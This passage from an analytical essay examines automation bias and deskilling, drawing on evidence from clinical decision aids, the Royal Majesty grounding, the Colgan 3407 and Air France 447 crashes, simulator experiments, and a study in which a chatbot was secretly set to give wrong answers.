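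An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, and those with asthma had presumably received the same intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore have predicted their risk of death well. Because the rule was readable, the researchers could check it against medical knowledge.

Caruana and colleagues concluded that the neural networks must have learned the pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommend sending them home.

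In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died, and used 46 facts about each. The model has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the patient's probability of dying and β₀ is a baseline score. Each *f*ⱼ gives the number of points that one fact, such as age, adds or subtracts, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. Doctors can inspect each of these functions as a graph. Based only on the two death rates in the viewpoint, asthma would subtract about 0.8 points, cutting the odds of death by more than half.

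A doctor who sees this can set the asthma points to zero or make them positive without rebuilding the model. But the right positive value has to come from medical knowledge, because the data don't show what happens to patients with asthma without the extra care.

On this dataset the readable model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The model was also as accurate as the best of the 1990s neural networks, according to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. So the pressure for accuracy that worries Cabitza in the viewpoint doesn't always have to favour opaque models. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

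The case is good evidence for the viewpoint's claim about opacity but less convincing evidence for its claim about context. Cabitza and colleagues write that the information about intensive care "could not be included" in the system. The neuroimaging researcher Raamana (2017), in *Are physicians worried about computers machine learning their jobs?*, calls this "simply wrong", because almost anything people can write down can go into a model. Raamana is right that a hospital can record who went to intensive care, but that would not have solved the problem, because the model's advice had to come before anyone decided where to treat the patient. Researchers also could not ethically collect the missing data, since they would have to withhold intensive care from people with asthma to see how many died.

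The case is also not evidence of how doctors respond to bad advice, because the researchers found the asthma rule before any doctor could act on it. Doctors might well have rejected the rule, since the pattern existed only because they already treated asthma as a danger.

### When experts disagree

Cabitza and colleagues support their claim about hidden uncertainty with a 2015 study of tumour cells circulating in the blood. Experts disagreed when identifying and counting the cells, and Cabitza and colleagues write that this undermined machine learning systems doing the same task. Raamana quotes a more mixed result from the study. Uncertain labels greatly affected one type of model, a support vector machine, but another, a random forest, was resilient to them.

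That weakens the viewpoint's statement that disagreement harms the most common models, but it doesn't refute the wider claim. Even a resilient model may give a single answer for a cell on which experts would disagree, and a doctor who sees only that answer won't know about the disagreement. Designers could reduce the problem by displaying the model's uncertainty.

Raamana also expects wearable devices to provide more and better medical data. That would help when doctors disagree because the data are poor, but not when they disagree about an ambiguous finding that they can all see clearly.

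### Accuracy and patient outcomes

The demand for proof of better outcomes is the strongest part of the viewpoint. An accurate aid helps patients only if doctors know when to follow it and following it leads to better treatment. Povyakalo and colleagues similarly warn that an aid's sensitivity and specificity may be poor predictors of its effect on clinicians' decisions.

Raamana applies this demand to the viewpoint itself, noting that a reader's sensitivity is only one of many things to consider when judging an aid. Neither the mammogram study nor Tsai's experiment, as the viewpoint reports it, measured whether patients were worse off. By the authors' own standard, their evidence of harm is as incomplete as the evidence of benefit they criticise.

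A trial of patient outcomes could also miss deskilling, because outcomes can stay good while the aid works, even if doctors have become much worse at working alone. Cabitza does not call for tests of doctors' unaided performance.

### Two replies

McDonald and colleagues, most of whom worked for the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb or the consultancy Evidera, accept that the viewpoint's concerns are justified but argue that they are not specific to machine learning and mostly reflect badly designed studies or poor analysis. The pneumonia case supports their argument, because the logistic regression model also learned that asthma lowered risk. Using logistic regression instead of a neural network did not prevent the error, though it made the error easier to find and fix.

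The same objection is weaker against the worry about over-reliance. If doctors give too much weight to aids in general, they will probably give too much weight to learned models too. In that case, evidence from an old mammogram aid is more relevant to the viewpoint's argument.

McDonald and colleagues fairly object that the viewpoint relied on six readers and ignored the benefit to the other 44, but that benefit was a small average gain for the group, not an improvement in every member. They also say that updated versions of such software detect more cancers. A better aid gives readers fewer errors to repeat, but readers may be no better at catching the errors that remain.

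They suggest that better training could address the loss among "experienced" readers, and that knowledgeable doctors may not need an aid at all. But Povyakalo and colleagues grouped readers by score, not experience. To follow this advice, a hospital would first have to test its readers without the aid to find out which ones the aid hinders.

McDonald and colleagues address opacity by pointing to methods that estimate how much each input raises or lowers a neural network's prediction. Such a method might have revealed the asthma pattern to someone who checked. It would be less helpful for a network that analyzes photographs of the retina, because its inputs are pixels, which mean little individually.

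Raamana is harsher, calling one of the viewpoint's conclusions "hilarious" and "a lazy argument". His best point concerns the source Cabitza and colleagues cite when they introduce deskilling, a set of interviews Timothy Hoff conducted with 78 American primary care doctors about electronic medical records and clinical guidelines. The doctors said they experienced deskilling, which Hoff attributed partly to their own actions and to pressures at work. Hoff did not measure their skills, and neither technology was machine learning.

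Raamana's own analogy is less successful. He compares the worry about deskilling to a fear that calculators will make people forget how to multiply. He doubts that people will forget entirely, but concedes that they may now multiply more slowly and may have forgotten a few tricks, which is a partial loss of skill. That loss matters little in arithmetic, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. But medical aids make mistakes, and doctors need their own skill to catch them.

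Raamana is right that the viewpoint does not show that machine learning has deskilled doctors, but Cabitza and colleagues had mostly written about what "could" happen, and a lack of evidence does not mean that doctors' skills are safe. *Robots aren't taking doctors' jobs and it's okay to be worried they might* (2017), a blog post about the exchange, says that neither side made much effort to acknowledge the other's valid points. It also calls the viewpoint "impressively negative" and says that nearly every paragraph could have recommended research to prevent the problem it describes. That is a little unfair, since Cabitza and colleagues do call for research on doctors' confidence and on models that can handle uncertain data.

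### The 2025 review

Raamana urged the authors to write a longer piece and make a better case. Cabitza returned to the subject in 2025, in the 40-page review with Natali and colleagues. By then he had replaced the viewpoint's task-based definition of deskilling with the newer one, and he and his co-authors treated upskilling inhibition as a separate problem.

The review also develops the viewpoint's claim about context by describing "semiotic desensitisation", a term from Cabitza's earlier work, in which doctors become less responsive to signs from the patient and attend more to records and decision support systems. On this account, neglecting context is a loss of skill. Researchers could test for it by checking whether doctors who have long used an aid still notice symptoms that are missing from the record.

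The review also discusses a more dramatic idea, the "second singularity", a phrase taken from the psychologist Gary Klein. It is the point after which people have delegated so much to intelligent systems that they have irreversibly lost their know-how. Elsewhere, Natali and colleagues describe it as a scenario in which people hand more and more decisions to AI and oversee it less. These outcomes are different, because doctors could delegate most decisions and still keep their skills through regular practice. They could also formally approve every decision but no longer know enough to challenge the AI.

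The claim that deskilling is irreversible would also need separate evidence. A doctor who is out of practice may be able to relearn a skill. Recovery is much harder if nobody in the profession remembers how to do the task, a possibility the review takes from the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley.

For the systematic part of the review, Natali and colleagues searched three databases for papers on AI in medicine that used "deskilling" or a similar phrase. They had 16 papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones, and found six more by following citations. Of the final 22, six are interview studies, 14 are reviews or essays, and two are opinion pieces, one of which is the 2017 viewpoint.

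Natali and colleagues do not describe any of the 22 as measuring how well doctors work without an aid. The interviews record what people expect or believe. In one, a participant argued that clinicians become experts through the number and difficulty of the cases they handle, so an AI that reduces their caseload could also reduce their learning. This account of upskilling inhibition is plausible but untested by the interview. The search could also have missed experiments that measured unaided performance without calling the result deskilling.

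The authors grouped the concerns in these papers into 17 types. Eight papers, for example, raise the possibility of poorer clinical reasoning and judgement. That count reflects how widely writers share the concern, not how often doctors' reasoning has worsened.

Natali and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper that used Tsai's experiment as a case study of automated systems weakening doctors' ability to make informed decisions. Sixteen years after the experiment, writers were still treating mistakes made with an aid present as evidence of deskilling.

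The review does cite measurements of skill from outside the set of 22. A 2025 review of experimental and other empirical work found that trainees' accuracy and speed at medical procedures declined markedly when they had fewer opportunities for hands-on training. This supports the premise that skills fade without practice, but it does not show that AI has reduced how much doctors practise or that their skills have declined as a result.

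Natali and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They write that conclusive evidence is limited, that much of the literature is speculative, and that researchers lack clear ways to measure deskilling or upskilling inhibition. They recommend studies that follow clinicians over time, as research on colonoscopy has begun to do. Cabitza has also worked on interfaces intended to keep doctors from deferring too readily to an aid.

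## Accident investigations

Carr opens his *Atlantic* essay with two air crashes from 2009, and in *The Glass Cage* he adds a cruise ship that ran aground in 1995. Government investigators studied all three accidents in detail, so readers can compare their findings with Carr's conclusions. The ship's officers trusted a failed position signal for more than a day. The two aircrews lost control after the autopilot disconnected and they had to fly by hand, and faded skill is only one of several possible reasons.

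### The Royal Majesty

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995, with an autopilot that steered by position data from a GPS receiver. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), who analysed the official report, recount that the receiver lost its satellite signal shortly after departure because the antenna had separated from its cable. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading since the last reliable fix. Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current pushing a ship sideways, so the error kept growing. The autopilot followed the estimate until the ship grounded on a shoal east of Nantucket the next day.

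When the passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground, it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had other ways to find out where they were. The ship carried a second receiver that did not need the broken antenna because it used Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land. It also had a depth alarm, but Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, reports that nobody had reset it from 0 to 3 metres when the ship left Bermuda. At 3 metres, the alarm would have sounded as the ship crossed two other shoals. One officer told the master that he had sighted a buoy on the planned route when he had not.

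The NTSB named the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge as a probable cause. This closely matches Carr's account, which presents the accident as an example of complacency and automation bias. Selinger and Sadowski quote him as writing that the ship drifted off course "despite clear signs that the system had failed". But the NTSB also blamed the cruise line for not training its officers adequately in the automated system, and it faulted the system's design. It did not conclude that the officers had forgotten how to navigate. They could have compared the two receivers at any time, so the accident provides good evidence of unchecked reliance but little evidence about deskilling.

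The same kind of error has occurred with a chatbot. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve the prose and run the result through other AI tools to check for errors, but had not read the final text before filing it. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite. Checking one AI tool with another was a poor substitute for reading the published cases, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers could not have confirmed their position by looking at the GPS display again. The lawyer presumably still knew how to look up a case, so this error also came from a failure to check rather than a loss of skill.

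### Flight 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, Continental Connection flight 3407 crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The regional airline Colgan Air operated the plane, a Bombardier Q400.

The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) describes how the trouble began before the autopilot disconnected. The autopilot was holding the plane's altitude, but the Q400 had no automatic throttle, so the captain controlled the engines by hand. He was approaching the airport too fast and cut the power almost to idle. As the plane slowed, the autopilot kept it level by raising the nose. For 18 seconds, a red-and-black band marking the stall-warning speed climbed towards the plane's actual speed on both pilots' airspeed displays, but neither pilot reacted. The first officer was busy with the landing gear, flaps and radio, and the investigators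 could not determine where the captain was looking.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. At 131 knots the control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The plane was not yet close to stalling. The crew had turned on a switch for icing conditions, which set the warning to come at a speed about 15 knots higher than usual, but they had planned their landing speed as if there were no ice.

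The captain should have lowered the nose and applied full power, but he pulled the column back and caused the stall. A safety device pushed the column forward three times to bring the nose down, and he pulled against it each time, the last time with 160 pounds of force. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which further reduced lift. The plane hit the house less than half a minute after the warning began.

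The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's response to the warning. It listed four contributing factors: the crew's failure to monitor their airspeed, their casual conversation when the rules forbade it, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing approach speeds in icing conditions.

Carr accurately quotes the finding that the captain's response "should have been automatic" but showed "startle and confusion". He then uses the crash to argue that overuse of automation erodes pilots' expertise, but the investigators did not name such erosion as a cause. Their closest remark was that the captain had relied heavily on the autopilot to stabilise the plane, which "might have contributed" to his poor performance.

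Their explanation of that reliance is a problem for Carr, because they concluded that the captain had never built a good foundation in flying by instruments. Between 1991 and 2007 he failed four licence or rating tests on his first attempt. When he failed the first, he was flying a small Piper and had only 125 hours' experience, so years of watching an airliner's autopilot cannot have been the reason. Relying on the autopilot later may have kept him from overcoming the weakness, which would be upskilling inhibition. But the NTSB thought his results in 2008 showed that he was getting better at flying his previous aircraft.

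Carr's account of the crash also omits several competing explanations:

- **Fatigue.** The captain had used the airline's crew room for his rest before the flight, and the first officer had travelled overnight from near Seattle. The NTSB found that fatigue had probably impaired both of them, but could not determine by how much.
- **Training.** Both pilots had practised responding to stall warnings, but only when they knew one was coming and without an autopilot disconnecting.
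- **Confusing procedures.** Colgan's routine for setting speeds did little to remind pilots of the icing switch. After the accident, another Colgan crew lost track of the switch while approaching Burlington, Vermont, and set off the same warning.

The Burlington captain was already flying by hand, so this lapse in monitoring can happen without an autopilot. She pushed the column forward, applied full power and landed safely. Her response shows that an ordinary airline pilot could make the recovery, though she did not also have to cope with an autopilot disconnecting.

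### Flight 447

Air France flight 447 was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left two co-pilots in charge while he rested. In its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the plane.

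| Time since disconnection | Automation and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Autopilot disconnects; airspeed readings are wrong | One co-pilot takes control and raises the nose |
| About 0:30 | Airspeed on the left-hand display becomes correct again | The other co-pilot has noticed the climb and asked him to descend |
| 0:46 | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The co-pilot flying selects full thrust and again raises the nose |
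| About 1:40 | The stall warning stops, although the plane is still stalled | The captain has just returned |
| 4:23 | Recordings end as the plane hits the sea | Nobody has identified the stall |

All three airspeed displays were giving consistent readings again about a minute after the disconnection, but by then other indications were misleading the crew. The computers treated measurements of the wing's angle as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning went silent when the plane was flying slowest. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

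The flight director, which displays crossbars showing a pilot where to point the plane, may also have misled the co-pilot. The crossbars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then reappeared just before the long stall warning, indicating a slight climb. The BEA thinks the co-pilot probably tried to follow them, though the flight recorder did not store their position. If he did, he relied too much on one aid while ignoring a correct warning from another, and a general tendency to trust machines would not explain both mistakes.

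The investigators attributed the accident to a chain of events in which the pilots' control inputs destabilised the plane, the pilots didn't connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure, and they never recognised the stall. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or use that procedure at high altitude. Their coursework had also taught them that the shaking of a stalling plane could mean it was flying too fast, although on the A330 only an approaching stall produces it. Fear of excessive speed would have given the pilot a reason to raise the nose, though Carr writes that he kept pulling back "heedlessly".

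Carr also writes that if the pilot had let go of the controls after the plane stalled, it "would likely have righted itself". This conflicts with the official analysis by the BEA, which concluded that nine seconds into the long stall warning, only a nose-down input could have brought the plane back within its safe limits. Later, even a crew that fully understood the situation might not have recovered.

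The French investigators, though, give Carr more support on skill than the American investigators do. They wrote that pilots did no manual flying at high altitude and that training did not make up for this, which limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills. An internal Air France review had also found that some pilots, including long-haul pilots, flew poorly. Automation had taken over the part of the flight in which pilots might have practised, as Bainbridge had warned.

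The missing training, however, mainly concerns whether pilots "acquire" manual skills, because it suggests that the co-pilots had never learned to handle an airliner manually at that altitude. Selinger and Sadowski, summarising Carr's argument, describe pilots "whom these very systems have deskilled", but neither crash investigation established that automation had deskilled the pilots.

### From single accidents to rates

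An accident report can establish that a mechanism occurred at least once. Trained officers on the *Royal Majesty* followed a failed signal for more than a day, with the means of checking it in front of them. The crew of Flight 447 lost control of a flyable plane within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. Few laboratory experiments could reproduce either situation, because volunteers know they are in no danger.

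But investigators choose cases in which something went badly wrong, so their reports can't show how often people handle the same failure well. The BEA partly corrected for this by comparing flight 447 with 17 similar events. The other crews seldom used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what the plane was doing. They made some of the same mistakes as the crew of flight 447, yet none of the known earlier failures had led to a large departure from the flight path. Crews therefore often misread the failure but rarely lost control. The comparison doesn't show whether the crews who coped had spent more time flying by hand.

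Fatal airline accidents of any kind are also rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Carr quotes Parasuraman's view that the long decline in crashes masks "a spectacularly new type of accident", in which pilots mishandle the plane after automation fails. The two 2009 crashes fit that description, but the overall rate does not show what share of accidents fit it.

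Accident reports also can't be used to count the crashes that automation has prevented. Suppose automation causes two crashes a year and prevents twenty. Investigators will write reports on the two crashes but not on the twenty flights that landed safely. To count those flights, researchers would have to compare flights that had the automation with similar flights that lacked it.

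## Laboratory experiments with faulty aids

Experimenters decide when an aid will fail and count how many people notice, so they can measure how often people miss failures, which accident reports don't show. The founding experiments used simple flight simulators. Later ones also plant errors in an aid's output and compare people who use it with people who work without an aid or with one that behaves differently.

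### Missing what the aid misses

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the plane's fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

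After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they could monitor the display well, but did so less when other tasks competed for their attention. Bainbridge's claim that concentration fails after about half an hour may still hold, since no session lasted longer than that.

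The result only partly supports Carr's claim that greater reliability makes people less attentive, because the main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, not between a good aid and a bad one. A routine that always caught a low share of malfunctions also counted as constant.

### Doing what the aid says

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who had a monitoring aid with students who had only their instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, the source of the totals given with the fracture example, has the fullest account of what appears to be the same experiment. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button when a simulated plane passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the students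 with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six of them it gave no prompt, and aided students often missed these events. On the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed 65% of these wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

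In the 1999 paper, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If an error when the aid failed does more than about 1.8 times the harm of an error when it worked, the students were better off without the aid. The paper's abstract, however, states that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated that result as a cause for alarm about cockpit design.

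Professional pilots have made the same kind of error. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

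### Why people follow a faulty aid

Mosier and Skitka proposed that people save mental effort by treating the aid's message as a substitute for looking at the instruments. A rival explanation was that people do look at the instruments but give them less weight because they prefer the computer.

To separate the two, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a plane with two engines. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most choices favoured whichever source was more reliable. In a version about an overheating car, the average for 69 other students was −0.01.

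When students were shown the conflicting readings, they had no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that many of those at the simulator had never looked at the gauges. In the aeroplane version, however, the scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

**Too much trust** is the explanation that writers in many fields favour. Jovchevski and colleagues list Romeo and Conti's 2025 *AI & Society* review of 35 studies among the works that recognise it as a primary cause. They also describe a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Participants who received an explanation of why the aid might err trusted it more, despite being told that it made twice as many errors as they did.

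Trust explains Skitka's simulator results less well. Her students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, and they knew that the gauges were infallible. They still followed most of the wrong instructions. Trust may better predict which people will make errors. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or who felt they could leave the monitoring to it, made more errors of both kinds.

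*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives divided attention the central role. This explains why Parasuraman's participants watched well when they had nothing else to do. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made no fewer errors than 48 students working alone. Divided attention may also explain this result, because the co-pilot in each pair had a stack of multiplication problems to solve.

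But people also follow faulty aids when they have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues report that a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks such as reading an electrocardiogram alongside a computer's interpretation. Lyell and Coiera pointed to the effort of checking the aid rather than the number of tasks. A person can check a message against a gauge at a glance, but has to read the electrocardiogram to check the computer's interpretation of it.

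The effort of checking explains much of what the attention account explains, because someone using a joystick has to look away from the target to read a gauge. It also helps to explain why the evidence on trust is mixed. In early experiments by Skitka and colleagues, where contrary information was easy to reach, a belief in computers' superior judgement strongly predicted whether people complied. The link was much weaker in later work, where finding the information took more vigilance. But the effort of checking cannot explain why anyone would follow an aid after seeing the contrary evidence.

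### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the aid without consulting contrary evidence that is readily accessible. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the aid anyway. The weak form can occur because people take a shortcut, divide their attention or find checking laborious, whereas the strong form seems to require trust in the aid.

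Their clearest laboratory example of the strong form is a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants in a game studied a stranger's past choices, judged how likely the stranger was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Before deciding, some received advice to cooperate, labelled as coming from an AI. Among participants who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% with the AI-labelled advice. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. These participants had already looked at the evidence and formed a view, so a failure to check cannot explain the change.

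Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to an aid can be sensible when it reliably and significantly outperforms people, but they deny that low confidence in one's own judgement is a sufficient excuse for deferring. They imagine a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few gig workers, but defers because the system is usually accurate.

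The charge of bias is fair, because the officer ignored a specific reason to doubt the aid in this case. Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing when they propose to detect excessive trust by checking whether decisions turn out to be correct, because a single wrong decision may come from a good policy. In the fracture example, a reader who cannot tell which films the aid gets wrong does best by deferring every time, even though this means giving up eight correct answers.

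Most of the simulator experiments can't separate the two forms. They record which buttons people press, not what people looked at first.

### When a check is worth making

A simple rule captures the cost of checking. Let *p* be the probability that the aid is wrong, *L* the loss if an error gets through, and *c* the cost of a check that always finds the error. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

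Suppose a clerk uses software to copy figures from invoices. Comparing an entry with the invoice takes 3 minutes, and an error that gets through takes 60 minutes to sort out later. Checking saves time on average if the software is wrong on more than 3/60, or 5%, of invoices. In the table, correcting an error is treated as taking no extra time once the clerk has found it.

| Software's error rate | Expected loss per unchecked invoice | Cheaper policy | Errors left in 1,000 invoices | Total time spent |
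|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | Check everything | 0 | 3,000 minutes |
| 6% | 3.6 minutes | Check everything | 0 | 3,000 minutes |
| 4% | 2.4 minutes | Check nothing | 40 | 2,400 minutes |
| 1% | 0.6 minutes | Check nothing | 10 | 600 minutes |

When the software's error rate falls from 6% to 4%, the clerk stops checking, and the number of errors in the finished accounts rises from none to 40. Stopping is still the right choice, because sorting out 40 errors takes less time than checking 1,000 invoices. So neither a drop in checking nor a rise in uncaught errors is enough by itself to show that someone is biased.

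The same rule shows when less checking is a mistake. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have compared the two position receivers in perhaps a minute, and the grounding cost about $7 million. If a minute of an officer's time was worth $7, the comparison would have paid for itself with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the accident.

An average error rate can also mislead. If the clerk's software is wrong on 1% of invoices overall but on 20% of handwritten ones, the expected loss on a handwritten invoice is 12 minutes, and the clerk should check only those. To do that, the clerk needs some sign of which cases are risky. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise Parasuraman and Manzey as finding that bias tends to increase when users lack information about the aid's confidence in each case.

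People also often miss errors when they check. If the clerk notices only half of the errors, checking is worthwhile only if the software is wrong on more than 10% of invoices. The person who saves effort by not checking may also not be the one who bears the loss. For example, a hurried lawyer saves time by not reading the citations, but the client may lose the case as a result.

Someone who never checks also cannot learn that *p* has changed. This may partly explain why Parasuraman's participants stayed more alert with the changing routine. Its behaviour in the last ten minutes was a poor guide to the next ten, so they had more reason to keep checking it than the steady routine.

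### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

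In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

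Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. They adopted its answer in 79.8% of the consultations where it was wrong. Because they often didn't consult it, they adopted the wrong answer on only about 42% of all the questions for which the chatbot was faulty.

It also does not measure the harm done, because the chatbot gave wrong answers that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Compared with them, people with the faulty chatbot were about 14 percentage points less accurate. If the chatbot made a difference only when people consulted it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they did. On that assumption, roughly a third of the wrong answers that people adopted replaced a right one, and the rest were on questions they would have got wrong without the chatbot.

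The chatbot was wrong about half of the time, yet people who had access to it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone. They were also overconfident, rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Those with access who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

In one of the other two experiments, a limit of 30 seconds a question lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave when they consulted it, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The checking rule predicts an improvement, because payment raises the loss from an error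 and feedback reveals how often the chatbot is wrong. Shaw and Nave combined payment and feedback, so this experiment can't show which of them helped.

These results suggest that divided attention is not a complete explanation, since participants had only one question in front of them at a time. The results fit better with an explanation based on trust, because people who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

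Shaw and Nave's experiments clearly show a high rate of commission errors. Shaw and Nave call what they found "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from automation bias by saying that people who surrender "stop deliberative thinking altogether". But they did not measure whether participants had stopped deliberating, and counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender, even if the participant had read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing. Participants also gave no answer of their own before consulting the chatbot, so the results cannot separate weak from strong automation bias.

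Wharton Executive Education (2026), writing for managers, reports the pair's view that AI is now "as influential in today's decision making as intuition and deliberation". This is a broad claim to base on seven trick questions.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also make worse decisions by ignoring an aid. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm does better than human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues trace this research to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, though Parasuraman and Riley had described a similar pattern, which they called "disuse", in 1997.

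One visible mistake is usually a poor reason to give up on an aid. Suppose an algorithm gets 10 forecasts in 100 wrong and a manager gets 20 wrong. If the manager drops the algorithm after its first mistake, the manager will then make twice as many errors as the algorithm would have.

Shaw and Nave cite a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore on the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", which found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. The two findings are compatible if people start out with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see one fail. Over-reliance would then be more likely where errors stay hidden, as when nobody tells people which answers were wrong, and aversion more likely where errors are easy to see.

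But conspicuous errors don't always lead to aversion. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received payment and feedback learned of many of the chatbot's errors. They then followed 92.2% of the right answers they had asked for, slightly more than the 87.6% in the control group, and rejected more of the wrong ones. Judging the answers may be unusually easy with puzzles, because people can rework an answer they doubt, whereas they can't check a forecast that way before the event.

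### What transfers to real work

Skitka's students took part for course credit and had two five-minute practice runs. Two of Shaw and Nave's three experiments drew mostly or entirely on people recruited online. But inexperience does not fully explain the errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts are susceptible to both complacency and automation bias, and a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Even so, the error rate among students is a poor guide to the rate among pilots or accountants.

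The experiments also differ from real work in their stakes and in how often the aid fails. By the checking rule, a student who loses almost nothing by missing a simulated gauge has less reason to check than a pilot. But Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events and the chatbot on about half of its answers, which gave participants far more reason to check than people have with an aid that hardly ever fails. The laboratory rates could therefore be too high or too low for a cockpit or an office.

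Rare faults are also hard to study in a laboratory. Each student in Skitka's experiment dealt with 100 events in a little over an hour. At that rate, an experimenter would need about 100 students to observe one failure of an aid that fails once in 10,000 events.

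## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

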